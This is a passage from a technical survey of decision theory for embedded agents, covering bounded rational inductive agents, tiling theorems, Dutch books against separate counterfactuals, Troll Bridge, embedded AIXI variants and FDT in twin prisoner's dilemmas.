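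The five-and-ten problem, where taking 5 is worth 0.5 and taking 10 is worth 1, shows how the conditions work together. A hypothesis that recommends 10 and promises 1 has a record of zero on any set of tests, because the agent gets exactly 1 whenever it takes 10. The agent can therefore reject this hypothesis only finitely often, so from some round on its estimates are at least 1. Since the agent does not overestimate, its average reward must tend to 1, which requires taking 10 in all but a vanishing share of rounds. A spurious counterfactual about 10 can't last, because a BRIA may ignore a promise only after evidence that it fails.

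Oesterheld and colleagues also use the Simplified Adversarial Offer. One option pays 0.5 for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's program picks the safe option on this same problem, and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent that always picks the better option can't exist here, since knowing its choice would make it choose differently. A BRIA, however, learns to take the safe option, because the hypothesis "take the safe option and get 0.5" is always correct, while the other option pays nothing whenever the agent takes it.

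By the usual standard for learning algorithms, this agent does badly. That standard is regret, the gap between what the agent earned and what the best alternative would have paid, and here the gap is 0.5 in nearly every round. Oesterheld and colleagues reply with a version of Newcomb's problem in which low regret is the wrong aim. Let p be the probability that the agent takes one box. One box pays 1/4 + p/2, and both boxes pay p/4 more than that. The agent's expected reward is then

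1/4 + p/2 + (1 − p)p/4

which rises from 1/4 when p is 0 to 3/4 when p is 1. Its regret is p²/4, which rises from 0 to 1/4. An agent that minimises regret always takes both boxes and earns a third of what it could have had.

### The auction and the reward theorem

To show that such agents exist, Oesterheld and colleagues construct one from an auction. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its current wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, such as 1/(n × i²) for the ith hypothesis in round n.

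Each hypothesis receives allowances that add up to infinity, so even one that has lost everything can eventually afford another test. The total allowance paid out per round shrinks to zero, so any average overestimation by the agent also shrinks to zero. Unlike in Garrabrant's market, a wealthy participant in the auction cannot suppress a good action, because a hypothesis can only make promises about the option it recommends, and a low bid doesn't stop a higher one from winning.

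If each hypothesis can compute its output for round t in time of order g(t), a BRIA can run in that time multiplied by a factor that grows as slowly as one likes. The factor can't be dropped, because some hypothesis could predict an agent that ran within g(t). That hypothesis could recommend whichever option the agent was not going to take and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test it.

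The main theorem on rewards generalises the five-and-ten argument.

**Suppose that in every round the agent can efficiently identify an option that pays at least Lₜ whenever the agent takes it, and that Lₜ is efficiently computable. Then in the long run a BRIA's average reward is at least the average of Lₜ.**

A companion theorem covers rewards that merely look random to an agent with limited computing power. Suppose the reward for one option is the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π and the reward for the other is a known amount xₜ. If no feasible calculation predicts those digits better than chance, a BRIA learns to choose the first option when xₜ is below one half and the second when it is above. In ordinary Bayesian theory, the only recommendation is to work out the digit.

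Oesterheld and colleagues point out that BRIAs learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem. The theorem gives this result when the predictor foresees every choice, including tests, because taking one box then always pays a million. The guarantee is much weaker when the predictor can't foresee every choice. In Garrabrant's variant, where the payoff depends on the inductor's forecast, taking 5 is certain to pay at least 0.005, and taking 10 at least 0.010. So the theorem guarantees only 0.010, although an agent that predictably took 5 would get 0.105.

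The guarantee also falls short of the best policy when the agent can see what the predictor has done. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, a hypothesis that recommends taking both boxes and promises the total in view is always accurate. A BRIA must therefore earn, on average, as much as taking both boxes would pay in the rounds it actually faces, which it can do only by taking both in nearly all of them. An accurate predictor then almost never fills the second box, and the agent averages $1,000 a round, whereas a policy of taking one box would earn $1,000,000. The agent still meets the criterion, which evaluates each choice by the reward in the present decision problem and takes that problem as given.

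### Two such agents in a game

When BRIAs play against each other, each gets at least its maximin payoff in the long run, provided its hypotheses include the simplest ones. A player's maximin payoff is the most it can guarantee with a fixed move, whatever the other player does. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, that is 1, from defecting. This result follows from the theorem on rewards and is half of what game theorists call a folk theorem. The other half is that, for any joint pattern of play that gives each player strictly more than its maximin payoff, there are two BRIAs whose play converges to a pattern arbitrarily close to it, whatever hypotheses they have to cover.

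Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, so BRIAs can learn it. Suppose both players cooperate in 95% of rounds and each estimates its payoff at 1.8. (The theory puts rewards between 0 and 1, so these numbers would need to be scaled.) In the remaining rounds, one player tests the hypotheses that promise it more than 1.8, and the other player defects. The hypothesis "Defect and get 3" therefore earns 1 in each test, 2 less than it promised. Its record falls without limit, and the agent may reject it forever, even though defecting would have earned 3 in most rounds.

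Oesterheld and colleagues contrast this with standard learning rules, including those that minimise regret, which always converge to defection in this game. Each player cares only about the current round, so threats of later punishment play no part. The cooperation depends on when the tests happen, and in the proof the two players coordinate their random choices so that each tests defection exactly when the other is defecting.

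The theorem shows that some pairs of BRIAs cooperate, but not which pairs. It equally allows near-constant defection, or a pattern in which both players cooperate 60% of the time and one exploits the other the rest of the time, with average payoffs of 2.4 and 1.2.

### Trusting one's own later choices

An agent that can rewrite its program might not keep its decision rule, no matter how well that rule learns. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) says that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them. Causal decision theory does not tile in Newcomb's problem, because a causal agent would prefer, before the prediction is made, to turn itself into an agent that takes only one box.

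To trust its later self, an agent has to assign a value to "I will do whatever I later choose" before it knows what it will choose. Every tiling theorem needs an assumption about how this value relates to the values of particular actions.

Sam Eisenstat proved a restricted theorem for agents built on logical inductors. Each day the agent chooses 0 or 1, and its utility is a computable function of the whole infinite sequence of choices, with later choices mattering less and less. The agent takes whichever action the inductor expects to lead to more utility, assuming the agent itself will make all later choices. The theorem assumes that the inductor's expectation for "the agent does what it chooses today" converges to its expectation for the specific action the agent takes, even if someone had tampered with the last few actions. Under this assumption, in the limit, the agent never expects to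 gain by letting any efficiently computable rule make its next few choices.

The assumption can fail in a problem similar to the Evil problem, where the environment gives a reward of 0 for the action the agent takes and would have given 1 for the other. The inductor comes to value each action at about 0.5, but correctly values "whatever I do" at 0.

Even where the assumption holds, the theorem covers little of what one would want from self-trust:

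- The utility function takes nothing but actions as input, so it is a fixed embedding with no place for a prediction that varies with the agent's choice. The agent learns to take 10 over 5 and to refuse XOR blackmail, but it also learns to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.
- The rival rules must be ones whose moves the inductor can work out in advance. A rule that responds to observations, or to the inductor's own future prices, generally falls outside the theorem.
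- The agent trusts itself for a fixed number of steps. An agent may be almost sure that it would keep swimming at each stroke and still not set out for an island that keeps receding.

A later sketch by the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor lets the agent choose its successor program together with its action. The linking assumption reappears as an exact equality: the expected utility of acting equals the expected utility of the action the agent takes, given that it takes it. The sketch also requires that learning it takes a certain action must not lower the agent's estimate of how well that action works. The agent must be able to compute the next move of any program it might switch to, so that it can copy the move and keep its own rule. Otherwise, it could have a reason to hand over to a program that knows something it doesn't. Finally, the agent must trust its future expectations, including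 those conditional on what it is about to do. Under these conditions, an expected utility maximiser is willing to be succeeded by another expected utility maximiser.

One critic objected that a logical inductor can't satisfy the condition about future beliefs for every sentence, because it never becomes certain of a true sentence that its axioms can't settle. Diffractor answered that the proof needs the condition only for facts the agent will have learned by the next step, but later became less confident even of that. The critic also thought the fairness condition was redundant, since a utility function that takes only actions as input must already be fair. Diffractor replied that such an environment may still contain a fixed predictor of the maximiser, as the Evil problem does. Another problem is that the sketch's central inequality holds only if the successor always takes its best action,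 which an exploring agent does not do. Without exploration, however, the conditional expectations in the proof may be nonsense.

### Tiling for updateless agents

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport prove their theorems for updateless decision theory. UDT1.1, which picks a whole policy at once, tiles almost trivially. If a policy's utility depends only on the outward behaviour it produces, then for any policy that includes rewriting the agent, another policy produces the same behaviour and utility without the rewriting. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions in one calculation and never has to trust a later calculation. They want results that respect the "Vingean principle" that an agent should be able to trust a successor whose moves it can't predict.

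UDT1.0, which picks each action separately, comes closer to this. It can get stuck on a poor combination of actions, so any theorem has to rule that out. Their first attempt assumes that if another policy is at least as good overall, then each of its actions also looks at least as good on its own. This assumption implies the conclusion but already contains almost all of it. Their better theorem is about a rewrite that forces one later action. The argument is as follows.

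1. By a fairness assumption, the rewrite is worth the same as pretending to make it and later taking the forced action anyway.
2. That is worth no more than the best available pair of a present action and a later one, where the present action involves no rewriting.
3. The agent expects at least as much from its best present action combined with "the later action that belongs to the best pair", whatever that turns out to be, as from the best pair itself.
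4. The agent is certain that the later action that looks best by itself is also the one in the best pair.
5. The agent knows that it will choose the later action that looks best by itself. So the value in step 3 is just the value of its best present action without any rewriting, and the rewrite can't be worth more.

Step 3 is the linking assumption, which Demski and colleagues call Faith in Joint Argmax. The agent must either know how good its later move will be or overestimate it, but it doesn't need to know what the move is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and concede that the assumption comes close to breaking the Vingean principle.

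These theorems take the agent's probabilities as given and leave out learning. An obvious next step is to use a logical inductor's early beliefs as the prior. Those beliefs can be almost anything, however, and an updateless agent would be acting on commitments it made while holding them. Demski and colleagues list extra conditions that might make such beliefs usable, but it is so far only a conjecture that these conditions would suffice for a tiling theorem.

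### A Dutch book against separate counterfactuals

The theorems so far leave open whether the value an agent assigns to taking an action may differ from the value it expects conditional on taking that action. Abram Demski argues that the two must be equal. His argument applies to any theory that evaluates actions by counterfactuals, whether causal or logical, so it also counts against FDT wherever surgery and conditioning give different results, as in the smoking lesion problem.

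A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent will accept although together they are sure to lose money. Write C(a) for the agent's counterfactual expectation of utility if it takes action a, and E(a) for its expectation conditional on taking a. Suppose they differ. The argument has these premises:

1. Just before deciding, the agent gives a some probability above zero.
2. When the agent bets in advance, it values the bet by its ordinary probabilities, and so by E(a).
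3. When it decides, it values everything, bets included, by its counterfactuals, and so by C(a).
4. The bets are small and separate enough that accepting them changes neither the agent's other beliefs nor its choice among the original actions.

Suppose a causal agent in Newcomb's problem thinks it equally likely to take one box or both, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. The opaque box is full with probability 0.5, so C(one box) is $500,000, while E(one box) is $990,000. Before the choice, a bookmaker offers the agent a contract for $200. If the agent takes one box, the contract pays the box's contents minus $500,000. If the agent takes both, the contract is void. Under the agent's conditional expectations, the contract is worth 0.5 × $490,000 = $245,000, so the agent buys it.

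At the moment of choice, the bookmaker offers to buy the contract back for $100. If the agent considers taking one box, it expects $500,000 under its counterfactuals and so values the contract at nothing. If it considers taking both, the contract is void. Selling is better in either case, so the agent sells and ends up $100 poorer overall. The bookmaker does not need to know which choice the agent will make.

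The agent observes nothing new between buying the contract and selling it back. It has not learned what it is going to do, because when it evaluates an action it only supposes that it takes that action. Even if it had, an agent that is sure to sell the contract back whatever it learns should not have bought it.

Premise 1 is easier to resist. A causal agent that has worked out that it will take both boxes gives one box a probability of zero. The contract is then worthless to it, and only the action it takes has to satisfy C(a) = E(a). Demski accepts this limit but replies that realistic agents are rarely certain of their choices, and that a decision theory should also give good advice to agents that don't always follow it. Still, the bookmaker's possible profit shrinks as the action becomes less probable, so an agent with limited computing power might reasonably tolerate larger gaps for actions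 it hardly ever takes.

A critic argued that an agent that explores might sell the contract without losing anything. Suppose the agent's intended action almost always goes through and the others happen only by forced accident. If selling is part of the intended action, the contract is void whenever the agent sells it. The contract has value only in the accidents, when the agent could still be holding it. Demski answers that the agent may escape in this way, but that causal decision theory still recommends selling in the accidents too.

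Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, give a related argument. They describe a single choice in which an agent can expect to lose money by following causal decision theory, and extend it to a Dutch book with bets at different times. In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, an earlier version of his argument, Demski is undecided about how much weight such results deserve, because evidential agents are also inconsistent over time, though they cannot be exploited in this way.

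### Troll Bridge

If counterfactual and conditional expectations must agree, the simplest approach is to use the conditional ones. Eisenstat found a problem in which this approach fails, and *Troll Bridge* presents it as a story. An agent wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely has a utility of 10, and staying put has a utility of 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll will blow up the bridge, for a utility of −10. In the purely logical version, crossing for a bad reason means crossing when PA, the system in which the agent reasons, is inconsistent.

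The agent looks for proofs of what each action leads to and takes the action with the highest provable utility. PA is consistent, so the bridge would hold. But PA can prove the following.

1. Suppose the agent crosses, and suppose also that PA proves that crossing leads to −10.
2. The agent would cross only if it had also found a proof that crossing leads to something better. So PA proves two different payoffs for what the agent does, and is inconsistent.
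3. The troll then blows up the bridge, and crossing really does lead to −10.
4. So if PA proves that crossing leads to −10, crossing leads to −10.

By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves outright that crossing leads to −10, so the agent doesn't cross. An agent that acts only on proofs could hardly do otherwise, since it can't prove its own consistency, but its certainty that the bridge would have exploded is strange.

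An agent that weighs probabilities can also refuse to cross, even though it could in principle judge an explosion unlikely and take the risk. Suppose its beliefs respect logic, so it is certain of whatever it can prove. Suppose it also follows a "chicken rule", taking any action to which it gives probability zero, so that conditional expectations are always defined. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule. By nearly the same proof, the agent again becomes certain that crossing is bad. It would refuse even if the explosion lowered its utility by only a millionth of a unit and a safe crossing raised it by 10.

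Exploration doesn't help either if the troll also punishes exploratory crossings. According to *Troll Bridge*, an exploring agent that uses a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, until it finds the proof and never deliberately crosses again. The paper doesn't include the derivation for this case. Some readers doubt that the argument carries over to agents that are uncertain about logic, because the step in which the agent examines its own code seems to assume that its beliefs already agree with everything provable.

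Others doubt that the agent is making a mistake. One commenter reasoned that an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so must have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. *Troll Bridge* replies with an analogy to chess. A player considering an unusual move should work out what follows from it on the board. If she starts from "I'd have to be mad to play that, so my later moves would be terrible too", she may avoid a good move only because it looks mad, and it may look mad only because she avoids it.

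The chicken rule was meant to protect agents from spurious proofs in problems like five-and-ten, but it works against them in Troll Bridge. Dropping the rule would bring back spurious proofs, which are the more common failure.

### Equal without being the same

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski answers that counterfactual expectations should equal conditional ones but not be computed from them. Suppose the agent stores separate counterfactual values of 10 for crossing and 0 for staying, and acts on those. When the proof supposes that PA proves crossing leads to −10, the agent's conditional expectation for crossing drops, but its counterfactual value need not. The agent may still cross because crossing looks good, and the troll doesn't punish crossing for that reason, so step 2 fails and the proof doesn't go through. With no proof, the conditional expectation also stays at 10.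 The two expectations therefore agree in the real situation, so a bookmaker can't exploit the agent, and they differ only under the proof's supposition, which turns out to be false.

The troll could instead punish anyone whose counterfactual and conditional expectations differ. Demski thinks this would spoil the problem. Agents that rely on conditional expectations don't cross, so if the troll punishes everyone who reasons otherwise, nobody can cross safely and refusing is no longer a mistake.

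It remains to explain why the two should agree, if neither is defined by the other. Demski hoped that learning would bring them together, but one natural scheme fails. Let the small box in Newcomb's problem hold $1 and the big one $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only that box. A logical inductor prices what the agent would get from each choice, and two views compete in its market:

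| | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal view | 10 × P(one box) | 1 + 10 × P(one box) |
| Logical view | 10 | 1 |

Suppose the causal view dominates and the agent takes one box anyway, to learn. It gets $10, and the market settles on $10 for one box. On the causal view, the money was already there, so the market's value for both boxes moves to $11. A trader who had bet on the logical view's value of $1 for both boxes has probably lost the stake for good, because no observation will show what taking both boxes would have paid on that occasion.

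Ordinary conditional bets avoid this loss because the trader gets a refund when the condition turns out false. But a logical inductor's conditional probabilities respond to proofs, and this stops the agent from crossing the bridge. Demski would like a bet that gives refunds but need not respond to a proof that crossing leads to disaster, as long as no crossing ever ends in disaster. That would mean giving up the usual definition of conditional probability as a ratio. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) doesn't construct such a bet, and it leaves open what learning guarantees and tiling properties the resulting agent would have.

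### Agents that predict themselves

Two papers from 2025 start from AIXI, an idealised learning agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight and plans for the highest expected reward. Like Alexei with his video game, it treats its own actions as inputs from outside the world.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study the most direct way to put the agent into its own world model. Their "joint AIXI" treats its actions and its observations as one sequence and predicts both with the same mixture of hypotheses. Let ξ be the mixture and w the initial weight of a hypothesis ν. To predict what follows action a after history h, the agent gives ν the weight

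w × ν(ha) / ξ(ha)

When joint AIXI considers an action, it gives more weight to hypotheses that made that action likely, so it reasons much like an evidential agent.

This way of weighting hypotheses can worsen prediction even in a trivial environment, such as one that repeats the agent's last action, a 0 or a 1. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some uncomputable sequences of actions, the mixture never becomes reliably confident that the next observation will match the action. The probability it assigns to the whole run of matching observations tends to zero, while the probability under ordinary AIXI's mixture stays above a fixed positive number.

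The trouble arises partly because some programs in the mixture may stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. If they are rescaled to add up to 1, the agent learns every computable deterministic environment, in the sense that the probability it gives to the correct next observation tends to 1 whatever actions it takes. It is not known whether this extends to environments with chance in them. Both results assume that an adversary picks the actions. Joint AIXI's own policy might never produce the troublesome sequences, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is not known whether the agent behaves well when it chooses its own actions.

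AIXI's actions are harder to compute than anything in its mixture, so no hypothesis in it describes the agent correctly. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) removes this obstacle. Its agents hold beliefs about whole universes, including themselves, and predict their own actions as well as their observations. A theoretical device called a reflective oracle enlarges the set of hypotheses to include universes that contain such agents. The agent then gives the true universe nonzero probability from the start, a condition known as a grain of truth. Under this condition, the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities, even if the other agents are learning too and the future doesn't resemble the past.

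An agent of this kind can take its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, and it cooperates with an exact copy of itself. It doesn't need to be told about the similarity, because its prior favours universes with short descriptions. A universe with two agents running related programs has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so the agent already expects to have something in common with its surroundings. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

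They define two kinds of equilibrium for groups of these agents. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is a best response given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its behaviour correlates with that of other agents. In an *embedded equilibrium*, each policy is a best response given the actual similarities between the agents. The classical Nash equilibrium does not account for these similarities.

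The convergence theorem shows that agents with a grain of truth come to play something arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. Accurate prediction constrains their beliefs about what actually happens much more than their beliefs about actions they have stopped taking. An agent can therefore hold a spurious counterfactual about taking the 10 while correctly predicting everything it sees and playing a best response given its beliefs.

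## How a well-defined embedding can misdescribe the world

An embedding returns a value for every action, but an agent can check only the value for the action it takes. The other values depend on assumptions about what would have changed along with the action and what would have stayed the same. If those assumptions are wrong, the agent can choose badly even though it perfectly predicts the payoffs it receives.

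### Two embeddings that fit the same record

Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself many times and always cooperates. The copy always cooperates too, so the agent gets a payoff of 2 in every round. One embedding uses the agent's action for both players. Another uses it only for the agent and leaves the copy's action as it was.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
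| Action in both places | 2 | 1 |
| Action in the agent's place only | 2 | 3 |

Both embeddings predict the 2 that the agent observes. They differ only in what they predict for defection, which the agent never tries, and that difference determines what the agent should do.

A more varied record doesn't help if the two players always act alike. In a round where both defect, the agent gets 1. Both embeddings give 1 for defection, the second because the copy did defect. They now differ on cooperation, for which the first gives 2 and the second gives 0. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* observes that a similar pair of embedders, in the game of chicken, are identical once the agent itself is the input.

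If a fault made the agent defect alone, it would get 3, as the second embedding predicts. But a defender of the first embedding could answer that the fault broke the link that embedding describes, and that deciding to defect is different from suffering a fault.

Copies of a language model are a real example. In the game in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a player who cooperates loses one point and gives the other player two. Two copies with the same weights and prompt have effectively the same probability p of cooperating, but each samples its choice independently. A copy that cooperates therefore averages 2p − 1 points, and one that defects averages 2p. The average over both choices is p.

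If the copies cooperate with probability p = 0.9, they average 1.8 points when they defect, 0.8 when they cooperate and 0.9 overall. If p is 0.1, the averages are 0.2, −0.8 and 0.1. Within a single model's games, defection always averages one point more than cooperation, yet the more cooperative model scores higher overall. An embedding that takes a single draw as its input therefore favours defection, and one that takes p as its input favours cooperation, even though both fit all the games.

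What the agent knows can also affect which embedding seems natural. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* describes two people who each choose A or B. A predictor knows that both will choose A if she tells each of them either that the other will choose A or that the other will make the same choice as them. Someone told that the other will choose A will hold the other's choice fixed, while someone told that the choices will match will suppose that they vary together. If she tells the two people different facts, they will disagree about whether their choices are linked, although both facts are true.

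MacDermott and colleagues make sense of such disagreements by pointing out that a causal model has to specify how one would measure and change each variable. "Changing the agent's policy" could mean changing what its source code compiles to on the agent's own machine, which leaves the copy alone, or changing what it compiles to everywhere, which changes the copy too. Each embedding is correct for one of these changes.

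Their mechanised causal graphs show where the choice arises. In such a graph, each ordinary variable has an extra parent called its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its other causes. A decision's mechanism is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from this rule to the mechanism that produces the prediction. An evidential agent conditions on its decision, which gives it evidence about its rule and therefore about the prediction. A causal agent sets the decision, so the decision no longer depends on the rule, while an FDT agent sets the rule itself.

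The arrow in Newcomb's problem is an ordinary causal one, because the predictor has studied the agent. With the twins, an arrow runs from one player's rule to the other's only if "changing the policy" means changing how the shared code compiles everywhere. So neither embedding is necessarily wrong. But the agent still needs to know which of these changes its own choice resembles, and its record contains no examples of either.

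### Copies that are not quite exact

The both-places embedding is most plausible when the copy is exact. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* argues that real agents trying to follow FDT would almost never be exact copies and would therefore defect against each other.

1. No real agent can carry out FDT's ideal calculation. It has to estimate expected utilities from samples, for example, or use rules of thumb for planning.
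2. Two agents will approximate the ideal in different ways. If an algorithm is the complete table of what it does in every situation, any difference between the tables makes them different algorithms, with separate nodes in FDT's graph.
3. Both algorithms derive from the ideal theory, so their outputs are correlated. But no arrow runs from one to the other.
4. An FDT agent sets the output of its own algorithm. This changes neither the ideal theory's recommendation nor the other agent's action, so defecting is worth 1 more whatever the other agent does.
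5. An agent that conditions on its output treats it as evidence about the ideal recommendation, and so about the other agent. If the correlation is strong enough, it cooperates.

For example, suppose the agent thinks the ideal theory is equally likely to recommend cooperating or defecting. Each player independently follows the recommendation 95% of the time, so the two act alike with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. An agent that conditions on its own output values cooperation at 0.905 × 2 = 1.81 and defection at 0.905 × 1 + 0.095 × 3 = 1.19. An agent that sets its own output still thinks the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect, so it values cooperation at 1 and defection at 2. With these payoffs, conditioning favours cooperation as long as each player follows the ideal theory more than about 85% of the time.

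This advantage depends on the agent not knowing what the ideal theory recommends. If it already knows that the recommendation is to cooperate, it learns nothing more about the other player from its own output, and the other player will cooperate with probability 0.95 whatever the agent does. Defecting is then once again worth 1 more than cooperating. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* excludes this case by assuming that nothing the agent knows screens off the correlation.

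The same problem arises for a causal decision theorist who claims that an exact physical duplicate of an agent *is* that agent, so that each controls what the other does. This would justify cooperating with a perfect duplicate, but a slight difference in the colour of their rooms would break the identity. FDT ignores such physical details, so its version of the claim is less fragile, but it still requires identity.

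One reply is that, for all the agent knows, it may be running the same algorithm as the other player. Let s be the probability the agent gives to this. Choosing cooperation over defection gains 1 if the algorithms are the same and loses 1 if they are not, so the agent should cooperate when s is above one half. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* argues that this is far too high to expect, since there may be infinitely many ways to approximate a theory and even the smallest difference makes the algorithms different.

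Perhaps small differences shouldn't count, though. According to *notes on can you control the past*, cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma requires only that both players run the same decision algorithm, which is much smaller than a whole mind. Another agent might make the same choice in a limited problem but behave quite differently elsewhere. The prisoner's dilemma is also simple enough that both players might solve it exactly, even if they have to approximate in harder cases.

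*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* argues that both players would have to divide situations into easy and hard in exactly the same way, because sets of situations that differ by even one member give different tables. That seems too strict, since two calculators that round square roots differently can still both add, and someone predicting a sum can ignore the square roots. But an agent allowed to compare only part of the table needs a way to decide which part, and FDT does not provide one.

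The players might instead agree on a standard way to approximate the theory, but they would have to agree very precisely, and an agent with more computing power would have to give up some accuracy to match a weaker one. Any such standard would also strengthen the correlation between the players' choices, which would help an agent that conditions on its own action at least as much as one that follows the theory.

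A cleverer idea is for each player to act as if it were setting the output of the ideal theory, from which both algorithms derive. This fails if each knows that the other is doing this. Each expects the other to believe that the ideal theory is playing against itself, and therefore to cooperate. Both then defect to exploit the cooperation they expect.

Conditioning doesn't guarantee cooperation either. If two developers start their agents from different basic principles and let them improve over time, the correlation between them could be weak. An agent with little computing power might also miss a correlation that exists. The argument therefore shows that FDT's graph can leave out a correlation that matters, but not that agents who condition will reliably cooperate.

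In Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent's choice depends on what the predictor models. If she models this particular agent, including its approximations, her prediction depends on the agent's own algorithm, so the agent takes one box. If she is just a good psychologist, the agent may take both boxes.

One reader objected that the argument gives too much weight to the rules for logical nodes. In the reader's view, a node is a practical tool for predicting what happens when an agent decides, and different agents may draw the graph differently. Two similar players can then share a node whenever treating them as one gives good predictions. This makes cooperation possible again, but the graph then depends on the agent's judgement of which differences to ignore.

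### When two processes run the same algorithm

The philosopher William MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that is just like ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when we would expect none. Whether the two calculators run the same algorithm depends on how we interpret the minus sign.

He also objects that FDT makes a small change matter too much. Imagine a series of predictors, from one too simple to understand what it is doing to one that models the agent in detail. At some point in the series, the predictor starts to count as running the agent's algorithm, and FDT's advice switches from two boxes to one, even though the predictors on either side of that point may be nearly the same.

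In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz worries that FDT's supposition changes too much. The agent supposes that FDT itself recommends something different, so everyone who has ever followed FDT would have acted differently too. In his example, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows having them would make him miserable, and he has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist.

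Suppose a man is deciding whether to have children, which would make him miserable. He values a good life at 100, a miserable one at 40, and never existing at 0, and he is 70% sure that his father followed FDT when facing the same choice. If FDT recommends having children, he exists and is miserable, which is worth 40. If it recommends against, he has a 30% chance of existing and having a good life, for an expected value of 30. So he has children, even though he already exists and nothing he does now can change that.

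A commenter replied that the case is impossible if every generation follows FDT with certainty, because it requires an endless line of ancestors. The commenter added that if the link with the father is only probable, having children still makes the man more likely to exist. Schwarz answered that he had meant a probable link, and that he saw no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here.

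Schwarz also asks whether supposing a different FDT output for one decision problem, P, should change the output for an unrelated problem, P′. If it does, an agent may choose an act in P because of the benefits of acting differently in P′. The definition of "same decision" therefore has to be broad enough that the supposition also changes the act of a slightly different twin, but narrow enough that it doesn't change acts in unrelated problems.

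A variant called pragmatic FDT avoids defining sameness. The agent starts with the choice that causal decision theory recommends. It then looks for processes in the world that match its own decision process once their inputs and outputs are relabelled. If f is the agent's process and g is the other one, they match when

g(α(x)) = β(f(x))

for every input x that matters, where α relabels inputs and β relabels outputs. For the foreign calculator, α leaves the sum as it is and β reverses the sign of the answer, so the two calculators match whatever their makers intended. A match may cover only some inputs. The agent works out what it would gain if its choice also determined what the matching process did, weights this by the probability that the match is real, and departs from the causal choice only if it expects to do better.

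An agent can look for matches with ordinary methods, such as testing two processes on many inputs to find one where they differ, or running randomised trials to learn whether a predictor follows people's decisions or only a gene that correlates with them. In the prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy, the agent cooperates if a match is more than 50% likely. The threshold is the same as before but easier to meet, because the two players have to choose alike only in this game.

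Pragmatic FDT accepts the jumps in advice that MacAskill finds embarrassing. The agent takes both boxes if the predictor goes by nationality, and usually does so if the predictor is a shrewd human with good but limited intuition. If the predictor runs a full simulation, the agent takes one box. An agent clever enough to tell whether it is inside the simulation takes one box there and both boxes in reality. The advice changes each time because a match that the agent can use has appeared or changed.

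This is a reasonable answer to the calculator and jump examples, but it doesn't settle which embedding is right. When tests show that two processes give matching outputs, pragmatic FDT assumes that setting one output would change the other, which the tests can't show. Pragmatic FDT can also go wrong in environments that respond to how the agent chooses, such as one that rewards the agent for taking its second-best option.

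Conditioning avoids part of this difficulty. MacDermott and colleagues note that an evidential agent doesn't have to decide whether it controls a physical act or the output of an algorithm, because evidence about either is evidence about the other. Similarity between agents can be a matter of degree, since it affects the strength of the correlation. But to estimate that correlation, the agent has to observe similar agents, and it still has to judge which ones are similar enough.

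### What the agent would have had to be like

When an embedding substitutes "cooperate" for the output of an agent that defects, nothing earlier in the imagined world explains the new action. In the causal version that *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* describes, the agent is the kind of person who defects until the moment of decision, and then it "magically" cooperates. FDT's surgery removes some of the inconsistency by changing every decision that depends on the same function, but it still supposes that f(x) is b when f(x) is really a.

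Yudkowsky and Soares are encouraged by how mathematicians reason about false conjectures. Schwarz objects that in a proof by contradiction, a mathematician accepts everything that follows from an impossible supposition. An agent that reasoned this way would conclude that if FDT recommended taking two boxes, the second box would be empty, would contain a million dollars, and would contain a round square.

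Ordinary choices in a deterministic world raise a similar difficulty. According to Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, standard theories of counterfactuals then have to reject at least one of two natural claims about what would have happened if you had chosen differently: that nothing would have broken the laws of nature, and that the universe would still have begun in the same way. Like FDT, these theories therefore have to alter something that seems fixed.

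The missing history matters in practice when the environment responds to more than the action. In the Evil problem, the money is always in the box the maximiser leaves behind. The maximiser's values for the two boxes were far too high for the maximiser itself, though they were correct for a simple program that always takes the same box.

*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) distinguishes two calculations. The agent can put an action into the embedding, or it can put itself in and then condition on taking that action. The second calculation gives a better estimate of what the agent will get, but like any conditional expectation, it is unreliable for an action the agent almost never takes.

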